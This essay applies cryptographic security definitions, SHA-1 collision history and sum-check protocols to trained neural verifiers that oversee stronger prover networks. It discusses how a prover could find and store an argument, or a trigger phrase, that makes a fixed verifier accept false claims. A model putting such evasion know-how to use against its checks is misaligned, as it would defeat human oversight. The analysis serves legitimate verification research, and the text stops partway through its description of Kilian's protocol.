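# Polynomial-time bounds and concrete compute budgets for trained adversarial provers

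## Provers, verifiers and the two ways to bound an adversary

An interactive proof is an exchange of messages between a prover, which argues for a claim, and a verifier, which is weaker but trusted. The verifier reads the argument, may ask questions, and then accepts or rejects the claim. Theoretical computer scientists devised the model in the 1980s to study how much a weak computer can learn from a powerful one that might lie. Machine-learning researchers have since adopted it because a large neural network can produce answers that nobody has the time or skill to check from scratch. They train the network to argue for its answers before a smaller network or a human judge.

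The arrangement works only to the extent that the verifier is hard to fool. Cryptographers often say that "no efficient prover can make the verifier accept a false claim", where efficient means running in time polynomial in some growing number n. A trained network, however, has a fixed number of weights (its numerical parameters). Its developers spent a known amount of computation setting them, and may have trained the network against one particular verifier. It is unclear what the cryptographers' statement implies about such a network.

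A prover might claim that 8,051 is not prime and send the factors 83 and 97. The verifier accepts if neither factor is 1 and their product is 8,051. Every composite number has such a pair, so a prover with a true claim can always succeed, a property called completeness. If the prover makes the same claim about 8,053, which is prime, no pair passes the check, so every prover fails, however powerful. This property is called soundness. The soundness error is the probability that the verifier accepts a false claim, and here it is zero. Checking a factorisation also takes far less computation than finding one. Vadhan, in *Computational Complexity*, uses it as an example of a problem whose solutions are easy to verify. No known algorithm finds the factors in polynomial time.

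*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) uses as its running example a piece of code and a description, partly in ordinary language, of what the code should do. The prover is a strong network that wrote the code, and the verifier is a weaker network that has to decide whether the code meets the description. The paper's definition allows errors on both sides. The verifier must accept a true claim with probability at least 1 − ε_c and, whatever the prover does, reject a false one with probability at least 1 − ε_s, where ε_c + ε_s < 1. This last condition excludes verifiers that ignore the argument. For example, a verifier that tosses a coin has ε_c = ε_s = 1/2, which sum to 1.

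A verifier has statistical soundness if its soundness error ε_s is small whatever the prover does. If the error is small only against provers with limited computation, the verifier has computational soundness, and the definition has to specify that limit.

### Two definitions of security

The asymptotic definition starts from a family of systems, one for each value of a security parameter n, which in cryptography is typically the length of a key. An adversary is efficient if its running time is at most a constant times a fixed power of n. Its success probability is negligible if it falls faster than the inverse of every polynomial, meaning that for every exponent c there is a threshold n₀ above which the probability is at most 1/n^c. The family is secure if every efficient adversary has a negligible success probability.

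The problem is the threshold n₀, which may differ between adversaries and between exponents, and which the definition allows to be arbitrarily large. If a family of verifiers has a proof of asymptotic soundness, the proof still holds after every member below n = 1,000,000 is replaced by a verifier that accepts everything. In *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography*, Boneh and Shoup (2017) first describe a cipher as one finite object, then admit that this was not the whole truth and that the mathematics requires an infinite family of them, from which a user deploys a single member. They also warn that the formal definitions model the intuitive ideas "only very crudely".

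The concrete definition applies to a single system instead of a family. It requires that no adversary with running time at most t and at most q queries succeeds with probability above ε. Bellare, Desai and colleagues (2000) use this style in *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* and stress that it applies to functions with a finite domain. They count queries separately from running time because an attacker can usually compute on his own more easily than he can obtain genuine samples of encrypted text. The designer can sometimes cap the number of queries. Bernstein and Lange (2012), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, give the example of a signing device that stops after 2^32 messages. For a verifier, it is natural to count each candidate argument submitted for judgement as one query.

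A concrete bound can be used to calculate how much advantage an attacker with a given compute budget could have. For the cipher AES with 128-bit keys, Bernstein and Lange quote a conjecture by Bellare and Rogaway, two founders of the concrete approach, that an attacker's advantage over guessing is at most about (t/T)/2^128 + q/2^128, up to small constants. Here t is the attacker's running time, T is the time of one AES computation, and q is the number of queries the attacker makes. Boneh and Shoup suggest 10,000 computers running for ten years as an upper limit for a determined and wealthy attacker. With one processor core per computer at 2.5 billion cycles a second, that is about 8 × 10^21 cycles, or 2^73. Even if one AES computation took a single cycle, the time term would be 2^73/2^128 = 2^−55, about three chances in 10^17. The matching conjecture for DES, an older cipher with shorter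 keys, divides by 2^55 instead of 2^128 in the time term, so under the same generous assumption the bound exceeds 1 and places no limit on the attacker's advantage.

### Polynomial is not the same as feasible

The polynomial-time definition counts an attack that takes n^10 steps as efficient and one that takes 2^(n/50) steps as infeasible. At n = 1,000, the first takes 10^30 steps, while the second takes 2^20, about a million, which a laptop finishes almost instantly. Rosulek's *Basing Cryptography on Intractable Computations* uses a cloud provider's 2018 rates to estimate that 2^99 clock cycles, a little less than 10^30, would cost about $2 quadrillion, roughly his estimate of all human economic activity since 300,000 BC.

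The exponential overtakes the polynomial at about n = 6,300, where both attacks take around 10^38 steps. The asymptotic ordering of this pair is therefore wrong at every size where either attack is feasible. The example is contrived, and most polynomial-time algorithms that people use have small exponents, but the definition does not require them. Rosulek points out that n^1000 is polynomial while n^(log log log n) is not. With base-2 logarithms, the exponent log log log n exceeds 3 only when n exceeds 2^256.

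Success probabilities behave the same way. Boneh and Shoup list 2^(−√n) as a negligible function and 1/n^100 as a non-negligible one. At n = 1,000, 2^(−√n) is about 3 × 10^−10, while 1/n^100 is 10^−300. The negligible function becomes the smaller of the two only when n reaches about five million.

### One network is a finite object

Asymptotic security is less useful for judging a single fixed network than these examples may suggest, because it does not provide even a rough guide that could be read with a margin.

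A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and its context is the maximum number it can take in at once. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of 1,000, there are about 10^5000 possible inputs. Because this number is finite, a table could in principle list the network's output for each input. A program that looks up the answer in this table never needs more than a fixed number of steps, so it runs in constant time, which is polynomial. The same is true of any other prover with the same context, including one that contains the answer to every open problem in mathematics short enough to fit. Restricting provers to polynomial time therefore excludes none of them.

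Fooling one fixed verifier is likewise a single finite problem, because only finitely many false claims and arguments fit into the verifier's context. If the verifier accepts any false claim, some short program prints that claim and the accepted argument. The asymptotic definition can't capture whether anyone can find that program when there is only one n.

In the concrete definition, Bellare and colleagues include the length of the adversary's program in t, so a table stored in the program counts toward the bound. Bernstein and Lange explain why with the example of a table that lists what each of the 2^128 AES keys does to a fixed input. An attacker could look up the key in almost no time, but the table's length would count toward t. Counted the same way, the table that replaces the language model adds 10^5000 to t, which exceeds any budget worth considering.

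### What n could stand for

Keeping the asymptotic definition for neural networks requires specifying which quantity grows. The three natural candidates lead to quite different statements.

Hammond and Adam-Day let the two error probabilities depend on the length of the input, which is the usual choice in complexity theory. The weights stay fixed while the claims get longer, for example from a one-page program to a thousand-page one. Such a theorem would show that the verifier's error against efficient provers vanishes as claims grow. It would not bound the error on claims of the length that people actually submit, since all of them may be shorter than the threshold n₀. A network with a bounded context also cannot read claims beyond a certain length, so most members of the family do not exist. Letting the network read a long document piece by piece from an external memory would remove this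 limit, but the theorem would still not cover claims shorter than n₀.

Alternatively, n could be the size of the network. This is closest to cryptographic practice, where Boneh and Shoup compare the security parameter to a dial that increases resistance to attack but also makes keys longer and operation slower. The theorem would then be about a method for making verifiers. A developer who found the present verifier too weak could train a larger one, and past some size the method would produce verifiers that beat every prover whose resources grew only polynomially. The theorem would establish nothing about the verifier already in service. The analogy with keys is also loose in a way that seems important, because a formula fixes what a cryptographic scheme looks like at n = 2,048, whereas a network with twice the weights comes from a new training run with its own data and random variation.

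The last candidate is computation per answer. The weights and the claim stay fixed, and n counts the tokens of intermediate reasoning that the network writes before it decides, or the number of times it runs. This is the only version in which the verifier the developer already has improves, and the developer could make it more reliable by letting it run longer. But the improvement has a limit. A network that sees only its last 1,000 tokens has finitely many possible states, so without randomness it must eventually return to an earlier state and loop from then on. Growth without limit again requires external memory. Even with that memory, the developer picks a particular n, say 10,000 tokens, and would need to know whether it is large enough.

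A theorem could settle that question only if it gave the error as an explicit function of n, including the constants and a known threshold. Such a theorem gives a concrete bound for each n, even if it isn't labelled as one.

### Uniform and non-uniform adversaries

An adversary can also be uniform or non-uniform. A uniform adversary is one program that works for every n, while a non-uniform adversary may be a different circuit for each n. *A Note on the Non-Uniform Model of Computation*, from an MIT cryptography course, explains that this is equivalent to one program that also receives an advice string for each n. The string's length must be polynomial in n, but its content can be anything, and the computation needed to find it doesn't count against the adversary's bound.

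Advice can make an undecidable problem solvable. No algorithm solves the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Suppose we number all pairs of a program and its input, and write the question of whether the n-th pair halts as a string of n ones. There is then only one question of each length, so one bit of advice per length answers them all. No algorithm can compute all of these bits, but the definition requires only that they exist.

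The course note proves that advice can also replace a non-uniform machine's random choices. Repeating a randomised algorithm enough times brings its probability of error on each input of length n below 1/e^n. There are 2^n such inputs, and 2^n/e^n is less than 1, so at least one fixed sequence of coin tosses gives the right answer on all of them, and that sequence becomes the advice. The argument is simpler against a verifier that uses no randomness. A prover that fools it once in a million tries can use a successful try as advice and fool it the first time.

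Cryptographers want such an opponent partly because a theorem that holds against a stronger adversary is a better theorem. The course note adds that the model reflects a real practice, in which an attacker who knows his target in advance does a great deal of work before the attack and stores the result. It also cites indirect evidence that advice does not make every hard problem easy. In *Another look at non-uniformity*, Koblitz and Menezes (2012) object that the model is unnatural and undesirable when a security proof has a practical purpose.

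Trained provers don't fit neatly into either the uniform or the non-uniform model. Their weights resemble advice, since a long computation produced them beforehand and the network uses them at every step. But training takes computation, and the non-uniform model allows the prover the best possible weights no matter how much computation it would take to find them. The uniform model does not fix this for a single system, because when n takes only one value, the best advice is a constant that a uniform program can also contain.

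### Why theorists use asymptotics all the same

None of this makes asymptotic security a mistake. The definition does a different job, and does it well.

One advantage of polynomial-time results is that they do not depend on the machine. The standard models of computation can simulate each other with polynomial overhead, so an algorithm that is polynomial on one is polynomial on the others. Concrete bounds can change with the model. Bernstein and Lange compare a random-access machine, which can fetch any entry of a large table quickly, with a circuit of simple logic gates, and find that some algorithms that take time T on the machine need more than T² gates. An attack that takes 2^60 steps on the machine may therefore need more than 2^120 gates. A claim of "100-bit security", meaning that the best known attack takes 2^100 steps, would then be false in the first model and true in the second.

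Asymptotic results also compose. Repeating a polynomial-time process polynomially many times still takes polynomial time, and, as Rosulek shows, a negligible probability multiplied by any polynomial stays negligible. A theorist can therefore build a protocol from a signature scheme, the signature scheme from a simpler function, and that function from a conjecture about factoring, without tracking the loss at each step. In a concrete analysis, those losses can add up. If each of the three steps multiplies the attacker's success probability by 2^20, a probability of 2^−80 for factoring becomes 2^−20 for the protocol, about one in a million. Bellare and colleagues remark that such losses leave users with less assurance or longer running times. Vadhan holds that almost all asymptotic results have a concrete reading, though often not a tight one, because researchers did not try to keep the constants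 small. That seems right for ciphers and signatures, where a reader can go back to the proof and insert a key length, but it is much less clear what one would insert for a network.

### Three budgets, and what a limit can rest on

A trained prover has three budgets, and the t and q of the concrete definition cover only two of them. Inference compute, the number of operations the prover uses each time it runs, corresponds to t. The sampling budget, the number of candidate arguments it may try against the verifier, corresponds to q. Training compute, the number of operations its developers use once to produce the weights, has no counterpart, because the standard definitions, as Bernstein and Lange complain, count the computation needed to run an attack but not the computation needed to find it.

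The compute budgets for training, for a single argument and for repeated attempts can differ by many orders of magnitude. Suppose that training takes 10^24 operations and producing one argument takes 10^15. A million attempts then add 10^21 operations, a thousandth of the training compute, but they may still be the most dangerous part. If the verifier wrongly accepts one bad argument in 10,000, and the attempts are independent, then the probability that at least one of 10,000 attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, about 63%. By contrast, a million guesses at a secret 128-bit number succeed with probability below 10^−32. The budgets also overlap if the developers train the prover against the same verifier it will later face, because every training example that the verifier judges is already an attempt.

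There are only a few kinds of grounds for claiming a limit on what an adversary can do, and one is a theorem. Bernstein and Lange quote a theorem by Bellare, Kilian and Rogaway about a common way to compute a short tag that authenticates a message, using a block cipher that scrambles blocks of l bits. For q messages of m blocks each, an attacker's advantage is at most their advantage against the cipher itself, with mq queries and slightly more time, plus q²m²/2^(l−1). With 128-bit blocks, 2^32 messages and 2^10 blocks per message, the added term is 2^84/2^127 = 2^−43. More computing power doesn't change that term, since it depends only on the block size and the number and length of the messages.

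The other part of the sum, the advantage against the cipher, is estimated from known attacks. Nobody has proved that AES is hard to break, so cryptographers take the best attack they have found in many years of trying as an estimate of the best possible. Vadhan describes the whole field this way, saying that proofs that a problem has no fast algorithm have so far been out of reach and that cryptography rests on widely believed conjectures. How reliable such an estimate is depends on how hard people have looked for attacks. The effort to break AES has been large and public, whereas a verifier that a laboratory finished training last month has almost no record of attempted attacks.

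The remaining option is to train a prover with a known budget, run it against the verifier and count its successes. If it fails in all of 3,000 independent attempts, its success rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to that prover, whereas the concrete definition takes the maximum over all provers with the same budget, including those that a different training method would have produced. The result also depends on which claims are tested. Hammond and Adam-Day distinguish a verifier's average error over a distribution of problems from its error on the worst one, and note that the average is by far the more common objective in machine learning, although safety-critical uses call for the worst case. Soundness concerns the worst case, and a prover that can choose its claim will look for the one on which the verifier is most likely to err.

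## A fixed hash function: attacks that exist but that nobody knows

A cryptographic hash function turns a message of any length into a short string of fixed length, its hash. SHA-1, which the American standards institute NIST published in 1995, produces 160 bits whether the message is a password or a film. Signature software signs this hash instead of the whole document because that takes less work. This is safe only if nobody can produce a collision, two different messages with the same hash. If a contract for $100 and a contract for $100,000 had the same hash, a signature on the first would also be valid for the second.

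Like a trained verifier network, SHA-1 is one fixed function, so cryptographers have already had to work out what security can mean without a growing n.

### Every fixed function has a short attack

SHA-1 must have collisions, because there are 2^161 − 1 strings of at most 160 bits and only 2^160 possible hashes. A program that prints two of these strings with the same hash needs to store at most 320 bits (40 bytes), plus an instruction to print them. It finishes almost instantly and succeeds every time. The statement "no efficient adversary finds a collision in SHA-1" is therefore false, and the same argument applies to every fixed hash function that accepts messages longer than its output.

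Counting a program's length as part of its running time excludes programs that contain enormous tables, but not a 40-byte program. Bernstein and Lange trace the problem to the standard definitions, which cover all algorithms that run within time 2^b. This set is a poor model of what an attacker can carry out, since it includes programs that nobody knows how to write.

People who call a hash function collision-resistant mean instead that nobody knows the algorithm that prints a collision. *A footnote on collision-resistance*, a post on a cryptography blog, explains that this is true of the newer function SHA-512, as far as we know. Such a statement could become false at any time, which makes it awkward to use in a theorem.

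An attacker who knows nothing about SHA-1's structure can hash random messages until two hashes match. Among k messages there are about k²/2 pairs, and each pair collides with probability 1/2^160 if the function behaves like a random one. The expected number of collisions is then k²/2^161, which reaches 1 when k is about 2^80.5. Cryptographers round this to 2^80 and call it the birthday bound. The best attack needs no more work than this, and an attack that exploits the function's structure could need less.

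### Adding a key

Textbooks repair the definition by replacing the single function with a family of functions, one H_K for each key K. The adversary receives a random public key K and must find a collision in H_K. Its advantage is its probability of success over the random choice of K and its own coin tosses. A program with one stored pair now almost always fails, because in a well-designed family any given pair collides under only a tiny share of the keys. With 128-bit keys and a separate pair for each key, a table covering even one key in a million would need about 2^108 entries.

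This definition works mathematically, but SHA-1 has no key. Rogaway (2007), in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, considers two ways to pretend that it has one. We could treat the 160-bit constant from which every SHA-1 computation starts as the key. But NIST never claimed to have drawn it at random, and it doesn't look random. With the bytes of each 32-bit word in reverse order, it begins 01234567 89ABCDEF FEDCBA98 76543210. We could instead suppose that NIST drew SHA-1 itself from a larger collection of functions, but nobody can say what the other members would be. Rogaway objects that both accounts depend on a random draw that apparently never took place. Neither account reflects the cryptanalyst's goal either, which is to publish a collision for the one function that NIST specified.

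The asymptotic version of the keyed definition also doesn't match real implementations. Pomcor's *Mapping a Formal Definition of Collision Resistance to Existing Implementations* points out that in Katz and Lindell's textbook, key length grows with the security parameter. A function that met the definition would therefore have to accept keys of unbounded length, which no real implementation can do.

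### Rogaway's explicit reductions

Rogaway's solution keeps the hash function fixed and changes the theorem. Traditionally, one proves that if an effective attack on a protocol exists, then so does an effective algorithm for finding collisions. For a fixed function, such an algorithm always exists, so the theorem implies nothing about the protocol. Rogaway instead states that anyone who knows an attack on the protocol also knows a way to find collisions. To make this precise, the theorem must include an explicit procedure that turns the attack into a collision-finding algorithm.

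His first example is the practice of signing a message's hash, which lets an inner signature scheme limited to 160-bit strings sign longer messages. A forger A receives the public key and may request signatures on messages X₁, …, X_q of its choice. It wins if it then outputs a valid signature on some other message X*. Two procedures, C and B, use A as a subroutine.

C searches for a collision. It generates its own key pair for the inner scheme and gives A the public key. Whenever A requests a signature on X_i, C hashes X_i, signs the hash with the secret key and adds the hash to a list. When A outputs a forgery on a message X*, C hashes X* and checks the list. If the hash matches that of some X_i, C outputs X_i and X*. The two messages differ because A cannot win with a message it has already asked about.

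B tries to forge a signature in the inner scheme, given someone else's public key and access to a signer for 160-bit strings. It runs A in the same way, except that it sends the hashes to this signer. It then outputs A's signature as a signature on the hash of X*. If the signer has not already signed that hash, the output is a forgery.

When A succeeds, the hash of X* either matches an earlier one, so that C succeeds, or it doesn't, so that B succeeds. Writing Adv for the probability of success, we get

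Adv(B) + Adv(C) ≥ Adv(A).

If A forges a signature half the time, at least one of B and C succeeds at least a quarter of the time. B and C each take little more time than A plus the hashing and signing. The 40-byte program does not make this theorem trivial, because the theorem is about what C does when given a particular forger.

The theorem has a weaker form, in which the procedures work on A's code, and a stronger form, in which they only run A and observe its outputs. In the stronger form, A could be a sealed device, a large program or, as Rogaway suggests, a human brain that happens to be good at the task. This form suits trained networks because developers can run a network without understanding how it produces its outputs.

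The same approach works for SHA-1's internal construction. SHA-1 cuts a message into 512-bit blocks and feeds them one at a time into a "compression function", together with the 160-bit result of the previous step, so the compression function has only 672 input bits. Given two messages that collide, Rogaway's procedure compares the two computations from the last block backwards until it reaches a step where the inputs differ and the outputs agree, which is a collision in the compression function. So if nobody can find collisions in the compression function, nobody can find them in the full function.

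Rogaway says his paper gives no guidance on how to recognise or build a function in which people will not find collisions. His theorem implies that if nobody finds a collision for the next 20 years, nobody can forge a signature by exploiting the hash during that time. He also shows that functions without keys cause no problem in the asymptotic setting as long as the adversaries are uniform, probably because one finite program cannot store a collision for every output length. But that requires a hash function whose output length grows, and SHA-1's is fixed.

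A collision can have a known formula yet be too long to write out, which complicates what counts as knowing it. *A Formula That Generates Hash Collisions* presents an explicit formula for colliding messages in hash functions built from blocks in this way. At least one message in each pair has a length doubly exponential in the security parameter. A length of 2^(2^n), for example, is already a number of more than 300 digits at n = 10. Rogaway's accounting excludes such cases because it counts every bit an algorithm reads or writes toward the resources it uses.

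### What it cost to break SHA-1

In 2005, researchers described an attack on SHA-1 that would take about 2^69 hash computations, about 2,000 times fewer than the birthday bound, but nobody could afford to run it. In 2017, researchers at the Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica (CWI) in the Netherlands and at Google found the first collision, which they estimated took 2^63.1 computations. According to Ars Technica's *At death's door for years, widely used SHA1 function is now dead* (2017), the same work on computers rented from Amazon would have cost $560,000 at normal prices, or $110,000 at off-peak rates.

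Three years later, Leurent and Peyrin's *SHA-1 is a Shambles* reduced the work for a collision to 2^61.2 SHA-1 computations, at an estimated cost of $11,000. This figure is not directly comparable with the one for the earlier attack, because the time a SHA-1 computation takes depends on the hardware. On the graphics card for which they give 2^61.2, Leurent and Peyrin put the earlier attack at 2^64.7, so the improvement was about elevenfold, not the factor of four obtained by comparing the original figures.

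They also carried out a more damaging attack, a chosen-prefix collision, in which the attacker picks two different beginnings and then finds endings that make the hashes equal. It took 2^63.4 computations, with an estimated cost of $45,000, but they paid $75,000 because rental prices were higher at the time and they lost time in preparation. They used the result to make two encryption keys, one in a victim's name and one in the attacker's, whose identity certificates had the same hash. A third party who certified the attacker's key would unknowingly have certified the other one too, and the attacker could then sign documents as the victim.

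The published figures were good estimates of what a known attack would cost. In late 2015, Marc Stevens of CWI projected that a collision would cost $75,000 to $120,000, and the off-peak figure for 2017 fell within that range. The same figures were much worse estimates of what the best attack would cost. At the rental price that Leurent and Peyrin assume, 2^80 computations on the same cards would cost about $4 billion. Both this figure and the $11,000 assume the same card at the same price, so the gap between them comes entirely from better attacks. This kind of error always makes the estimate too high, because a new discovery can lower the cost of the best known attack but cannot raise it.

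On the other hand, the weakening of SHA-1 was expected. SHA-1 processes each block in 80 steps, and before 2017 several teams had found collisions in shortened versions, first with 64 steps, using 2^35 computations, and eventually with 75 steps, using 2^57.7. NIST deprecated the function in 2011, six years before the first collision in the full version. But such warnings depend on people publishing what they find. The makers of Flame, an espionage program discovered in 2012, had kept secret the collision attack it used against the older hash function MD5.

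Collisions in SHA-1 had existed since the function was published in 1995. The only change in 2017 was that some people found one, and once they published it, anyone could copy it without repeating the search.

### From collisions to a verifier's errors

Like SHA-1, a trained verifier with frozen weights is a fixed function. If it accepts even one false claim, a program that fools it exists, even if nobody knows it. The program only has to print the accepted argument, and storing an argument of 1,000 tokens takes about two kilobytes. A guarantee that no prover within a given compute budget can fool the verifier is therefore false for any budget that allows printing a page or two of text. Only the compute needed to find the argument can be bounded, and for a trained prover that includes the training compute.

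A counting argument proves that SHA-1 has collisions, but no such argument proves that a verifier makes errors. A verifier that checks a factorization by multiplying the two factors, for example, makes none. Nobody can test a network on every possible input to show that it is equally reliable, however, so it seems prudent to assume that it makes some errors.

The number of errors a short program can exploit also matters. *Multi-Collision Resistance* (Bitansky, Kalai and Paneth, 2017) proposes a security notion for hash functions without keys: an efficient adversary can't find many more inputs with the same hash than its stored advice would account for. The paper shows that such functions would be enough to build a three-message proof system that reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim. SHA-1 does not fit this notion well. After a collision, the computations for both messages are in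 the same internal state, so an attacker can search for a second collision from that state and append either half of it to either message. This gives four messages with one hash, and 64 collisions in a row give 2^64 messages. Leurent and Peyrin estimate that using this technique to attack systems that combine SHA-1 with MD5 would cost about $720,000. A verifier could have a similar weakness if some phrase made it accept whatever argument came before, because a few stored words would then be enough to pass off an enormous number of false claims.

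Theorems like Rogaway's can also be proved for systems that contain a trained verifier. Suppose a system splits a long argument into 100 steps and accepts the conclusion only if the verifier accepts every step. Suppose also that the conclusion is true if every step is correct. If a prover gets a false conclusion accepted, the verifier must have accepted at least one incorrect step. A procedure that runs the prover and outputs one of the 100 steps at random therefore finds such an error with at least 1/100 of the prover's success probability. So if nobody with a given compute budget can find an error with probability above one in a million, nobody with about the same budget can fool the system with probability above one in 10,000.

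The procedure has to choose at random because it has no way to identify which step is wrong, and the analogy with hash functions is weakest on this point. Anyone can check an alleged collision in a fraction of a second by hashing both messages. To check an alleged error of a verifier, we need to know that the claim is false, and if that were easy we would not need the verifier. A public challenge to find a false claim that a given network accepts would therefore have an undisputed score, as a challenge to find a SHA-1 collision does, only for claims that somebody can show to be true or false by other means.

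Cryptographers assumed that SHA-1 collisions were hard to find and based their protocols' security proofs on that assumption. They never derived it from the hardness of an older problem such as factoring. The assumption was reasonable because many protocols depended on SHA-1 and many people had tried to break it. A theorem about the 100-step system also rests on an assumption about its component, but when the component is a newly trained verifier, hardly anyone has tried to break it.

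The birthday bound uses the length of a hash function's output to determine how much compute a blind search for collisions needs. Verifiers also lack a comparable bound, because the compute needed depends on how often the verifier wrongly accepts the arguments that a particular prover submits, and we can only learn this rate by measuring it.

### Red-teaming as a replacement for cryptanalysis

One could reply that SHA-1 had no record of withstanding attacks in 1995 either, and that a developer can build such a record for a verifier by red-teaming it, which means having people or other networks search for its failures. The developer could freeze the verifier, give outsiders access and pay them for every error they find on claims with known answers. Publishing the failed attempts and the compute spent on them would document the effort more exactly than cryptanalysts usually do.

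I think this reply is right, but failed attempts alone support only modest bounds. To show with 95% confidence that a prover's success rate per attempt is below 2^−40, the developer would need about 3 × 2^40 independent failures, which is more than three trillion. Cryptanalysts can give much larger figures because they understand the function's structure well enough to calculate how much computation an attack would take, even when they can't run it. The 2^69 estimate was published twelve years before anyone computed a collision. To make a comparable calculation for a verifier, the developer would need to explain why the network accepts the arguments it does.

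Frequent retraining weakens the record further. SHA-1 did not change in the 22 years before its first collision was found, so all the work on attacking it tested the same function. If a developer retrains the verifier every month and uses 10^21 operations to red-team each version, the total after a year is 1.2 × 10^22 operations, but only 10^21 of them tested the version now in service.

Only experiments can show how much tests of earlier versions reveal about the current one, and the history of hash functions suggests caution. SHA-1 differs from its predecessor SHA-0 only by a small rotation of bits in the step that expands the message. Leurent and Peyrin recount that an early strategy broke SHA-0 but failed against SHA-1 because of this rotation. Yet cryptanalysts later attacked SHA-1 with techniques first developed for SHA-0. If verifiers are like hash functions in this respect, then after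 each retraining attackers will keep much of what they have learned, while the developer will have to collect most of the evidence of resistance again.

One advantage of retraining is that it can make stored attacks useless. A developer who trains each version from a fresh random seed makes the random draw that NIST apparently never made, and the seed serves as the key. An argument that a prover stored before the draw works only if it fools a large share of the verifiers that the training method can produce. The developer can estimate this share by training 100 verifiers with different seeds and counting how many accept the argument. Few will accept it if the errors come mainly from the random starting weights, but most will if the errors come from the training data, which all 100 share. In that case, a new seed offers little protection. Once a prover can train against the version in service,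 the developer again depends on how hard it is to find an error in that one network, and has at most a month of testing from which to judge this.

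## Interactive proofs and succinct arguments: soundness with and without a limit on the prover

Some verifiers remain sound however much computation went into the search for an error. Such a verifier chooses its questions at random after the prover has stated its claim, so the prover cannot use training or stored advice to predict them. Cryptographers have also designed verifiers that need less computation but are sound only if the prover's computation is limited.

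### One round of the sum-check protocol

The standard example of an interactive proof is the sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992. The prover claims that a known polynomial g sums to c over all inputs in which each variable is 0 or 1. With n variables, the sum has 2^n terms, too many for the verifier to add up. The protocol replaces the addition with n short rounds and one evaluation of g. Many other claims can be put in this form, including claims about how many inputs satisfy a logical formula or what a neural network outputs.

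All arithmetic takes place in a finite field, such as the integers modulo 97. Take g(x, y) = 3x²y + 2x + 5y. Its values at the four inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 0, 5, 2 and 10, so the true sum is 17. Suppose the prover claims the sum is 25.

In the first round, the verifier asks for the polynomial g(x, 0) + g(x, 1). The correct answer, 3x² + 4x + 5, has values 5 and 12 at x = 0 and x = 1, which add up to 17, so a prover that claimed 25 can't send it. It can instead send 4x² − x + 11, whose values 11 and 14 add up to 25. The verifier then draws a random v from the 97 field elements and replaces the original claim with a smaller one, that g(v, 0) + g(v, 1) equals the value of the prover's polynomial at v.

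If v is 2 or 3, the false polynomial agrees with the true one, so the smaller claim is true and the prover can finish honestly. For the other 95 values of v, the smaller claim is false. If v = 10, for example, the correct value is 54, but the prover has committed to 13 and has to defend that value in the next round.

The false polynomial in this example agrees with the true one at two points, the most possible for two different polynomials of degree 2. The prover therefore escapes detection in the first round with probability at most 2/97. Since g has degree 1 in y, the second round adds at most 1/97. No variables are then left, and the verifier itself computes g at the random point. The soundness error is therefore at most 3/97, or about 3%. In general, for a polynomial in n variables with degree at most μ in each, the error is at most μn divided by the size of the field.

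Real systems use much larger fields. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026) describes a system that lets a developer prove how well a hidden language model predicts texts an auditor chose. Its longest sum-check covers 2^23 table entries, about eight million, in a field of about 2^255 elements. With degree 4 and 23 rounds (doubling the table adds only one), the error is at most 92/2^255, which is below 2^−248.

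This bound does not depend on how much computation the prover does. Unlimited time would only help a prover find the best lie sooner, and a prover that attempted the protocol 2^40 times would still succeed with probability below 2^−208. The bound holds only if the prover cannot predict the verifier's random numbers before sending its polynomial. A prover that knew v would be 2 could get the verifier to accept the lie every time.

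### Models that prove their own answers

In 2024, Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum proposed training networks against verifiers with this kind of soundness. A self-proving model gives an answer and then responds to the verifier's questions about it. The verifier is a fixed, handwritten algorithm, which Hammond and Adam-Day contrast with their own trained verifiers.

Computing a greatest common divisor illustrates this. For 1,071 and 462, the model could answer 21 and send −3 and 7 as its proof. The verifier checks that 21 divides both inputs and that −3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = 21. The second check shows that every common divisor of the inputs also divides 21, so none is larger than 21. A wrong answer has no valid proof, so the soundness error is zero.

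In *Self-Proving Models*, a lecture at MIT, Paradise (2026) defines the goal of training as a model that convinces the verifier with high probability p on an input drawn from a given distribution. If the verifier's soundness error is ε_s, the model's answer is correct with probability at least p − ε_s, because the answer is both wrong and accepted with probability at most ε_s. This bound is an average over inputs, but the user also gets a guarantee for each input that the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most ε_s.

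Paradise presents two training methods. Transcript learning collects conversations between the verifier and an honest prover and trains the network to reproduce them. A theorem gives a sufficient number of conversations, which grows with the inverse square of the permitted failure rate, so halving that rate quadruples the number. The theorem assumes that the training objective is concave, which rules out local peaks lower than the global one. Real networks do not generally satisfy this assumption, so the theorem does not predict how many conversations they need. Reinforcement learning from verifier feedback needs no honest prover. The network generates its own conversations, and training makes the accepted ones more likely. This method can start only once the verifier accepts some of the network's conversations.

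This second method trains the prover directly against the verifier it will later face. That would be dangerous if the verifier made exploitable errors, but with ε_s = 2^−40, a billion training attempts produce on average at most 0.001 false acceptances. Even if one occurred, the network could not learn a reusable trick from it, because its chance of fooling the verifier the next time would still be at most 2^−40. More training compute can therefore raise p, the rate at which the network proves correct answers, and bad training can leave p low, but neither affects ε_s.

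The approach covers more than arithmetic. Paradise cites the theorem that every claim a computer can decide using polynomial memory has an efficient interactive verifier. But the theorem does not guarantee an efficient prover, and a network can learn to act as the honest prover only if the honest prover's computation is feasible.

### Kilian's and Micali's construction

Interactive proofs can take many rounds, and in a sum-check the verifier has to evaluate g at the end. If g contains a model's secret weights or a table of a billion entries, the verifier can't do this without help. Kilian's 1992 protocol avoids both problems, but it is sound only against provers with limited computing power.

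It starts from a probabilistically checkable proof, a way of rewriting an ordinary proof as a longer string in which any error spreads to many places. The verifier can then check the proof by reading a few random positions. This works only if the prover cannot change the string after seeing which positions the verifier wants. Sending the whole string would prevent that, but would also defeat the purpose. Kilian uses a hash tree instead:

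1. The prover splits the string into blocks and hashes each block. It hashes these hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash, the root, remains. It sends the root.
2. The verifier draws random positions.
3. For each position, the prover sends the block and the neighbouring hash at every level of the tree.
4. The verifier recomputes the hashes from the block up to the root and rejects if the result differs from the root it received. If all the roots match, it checks the blocks as it would have checked the string.

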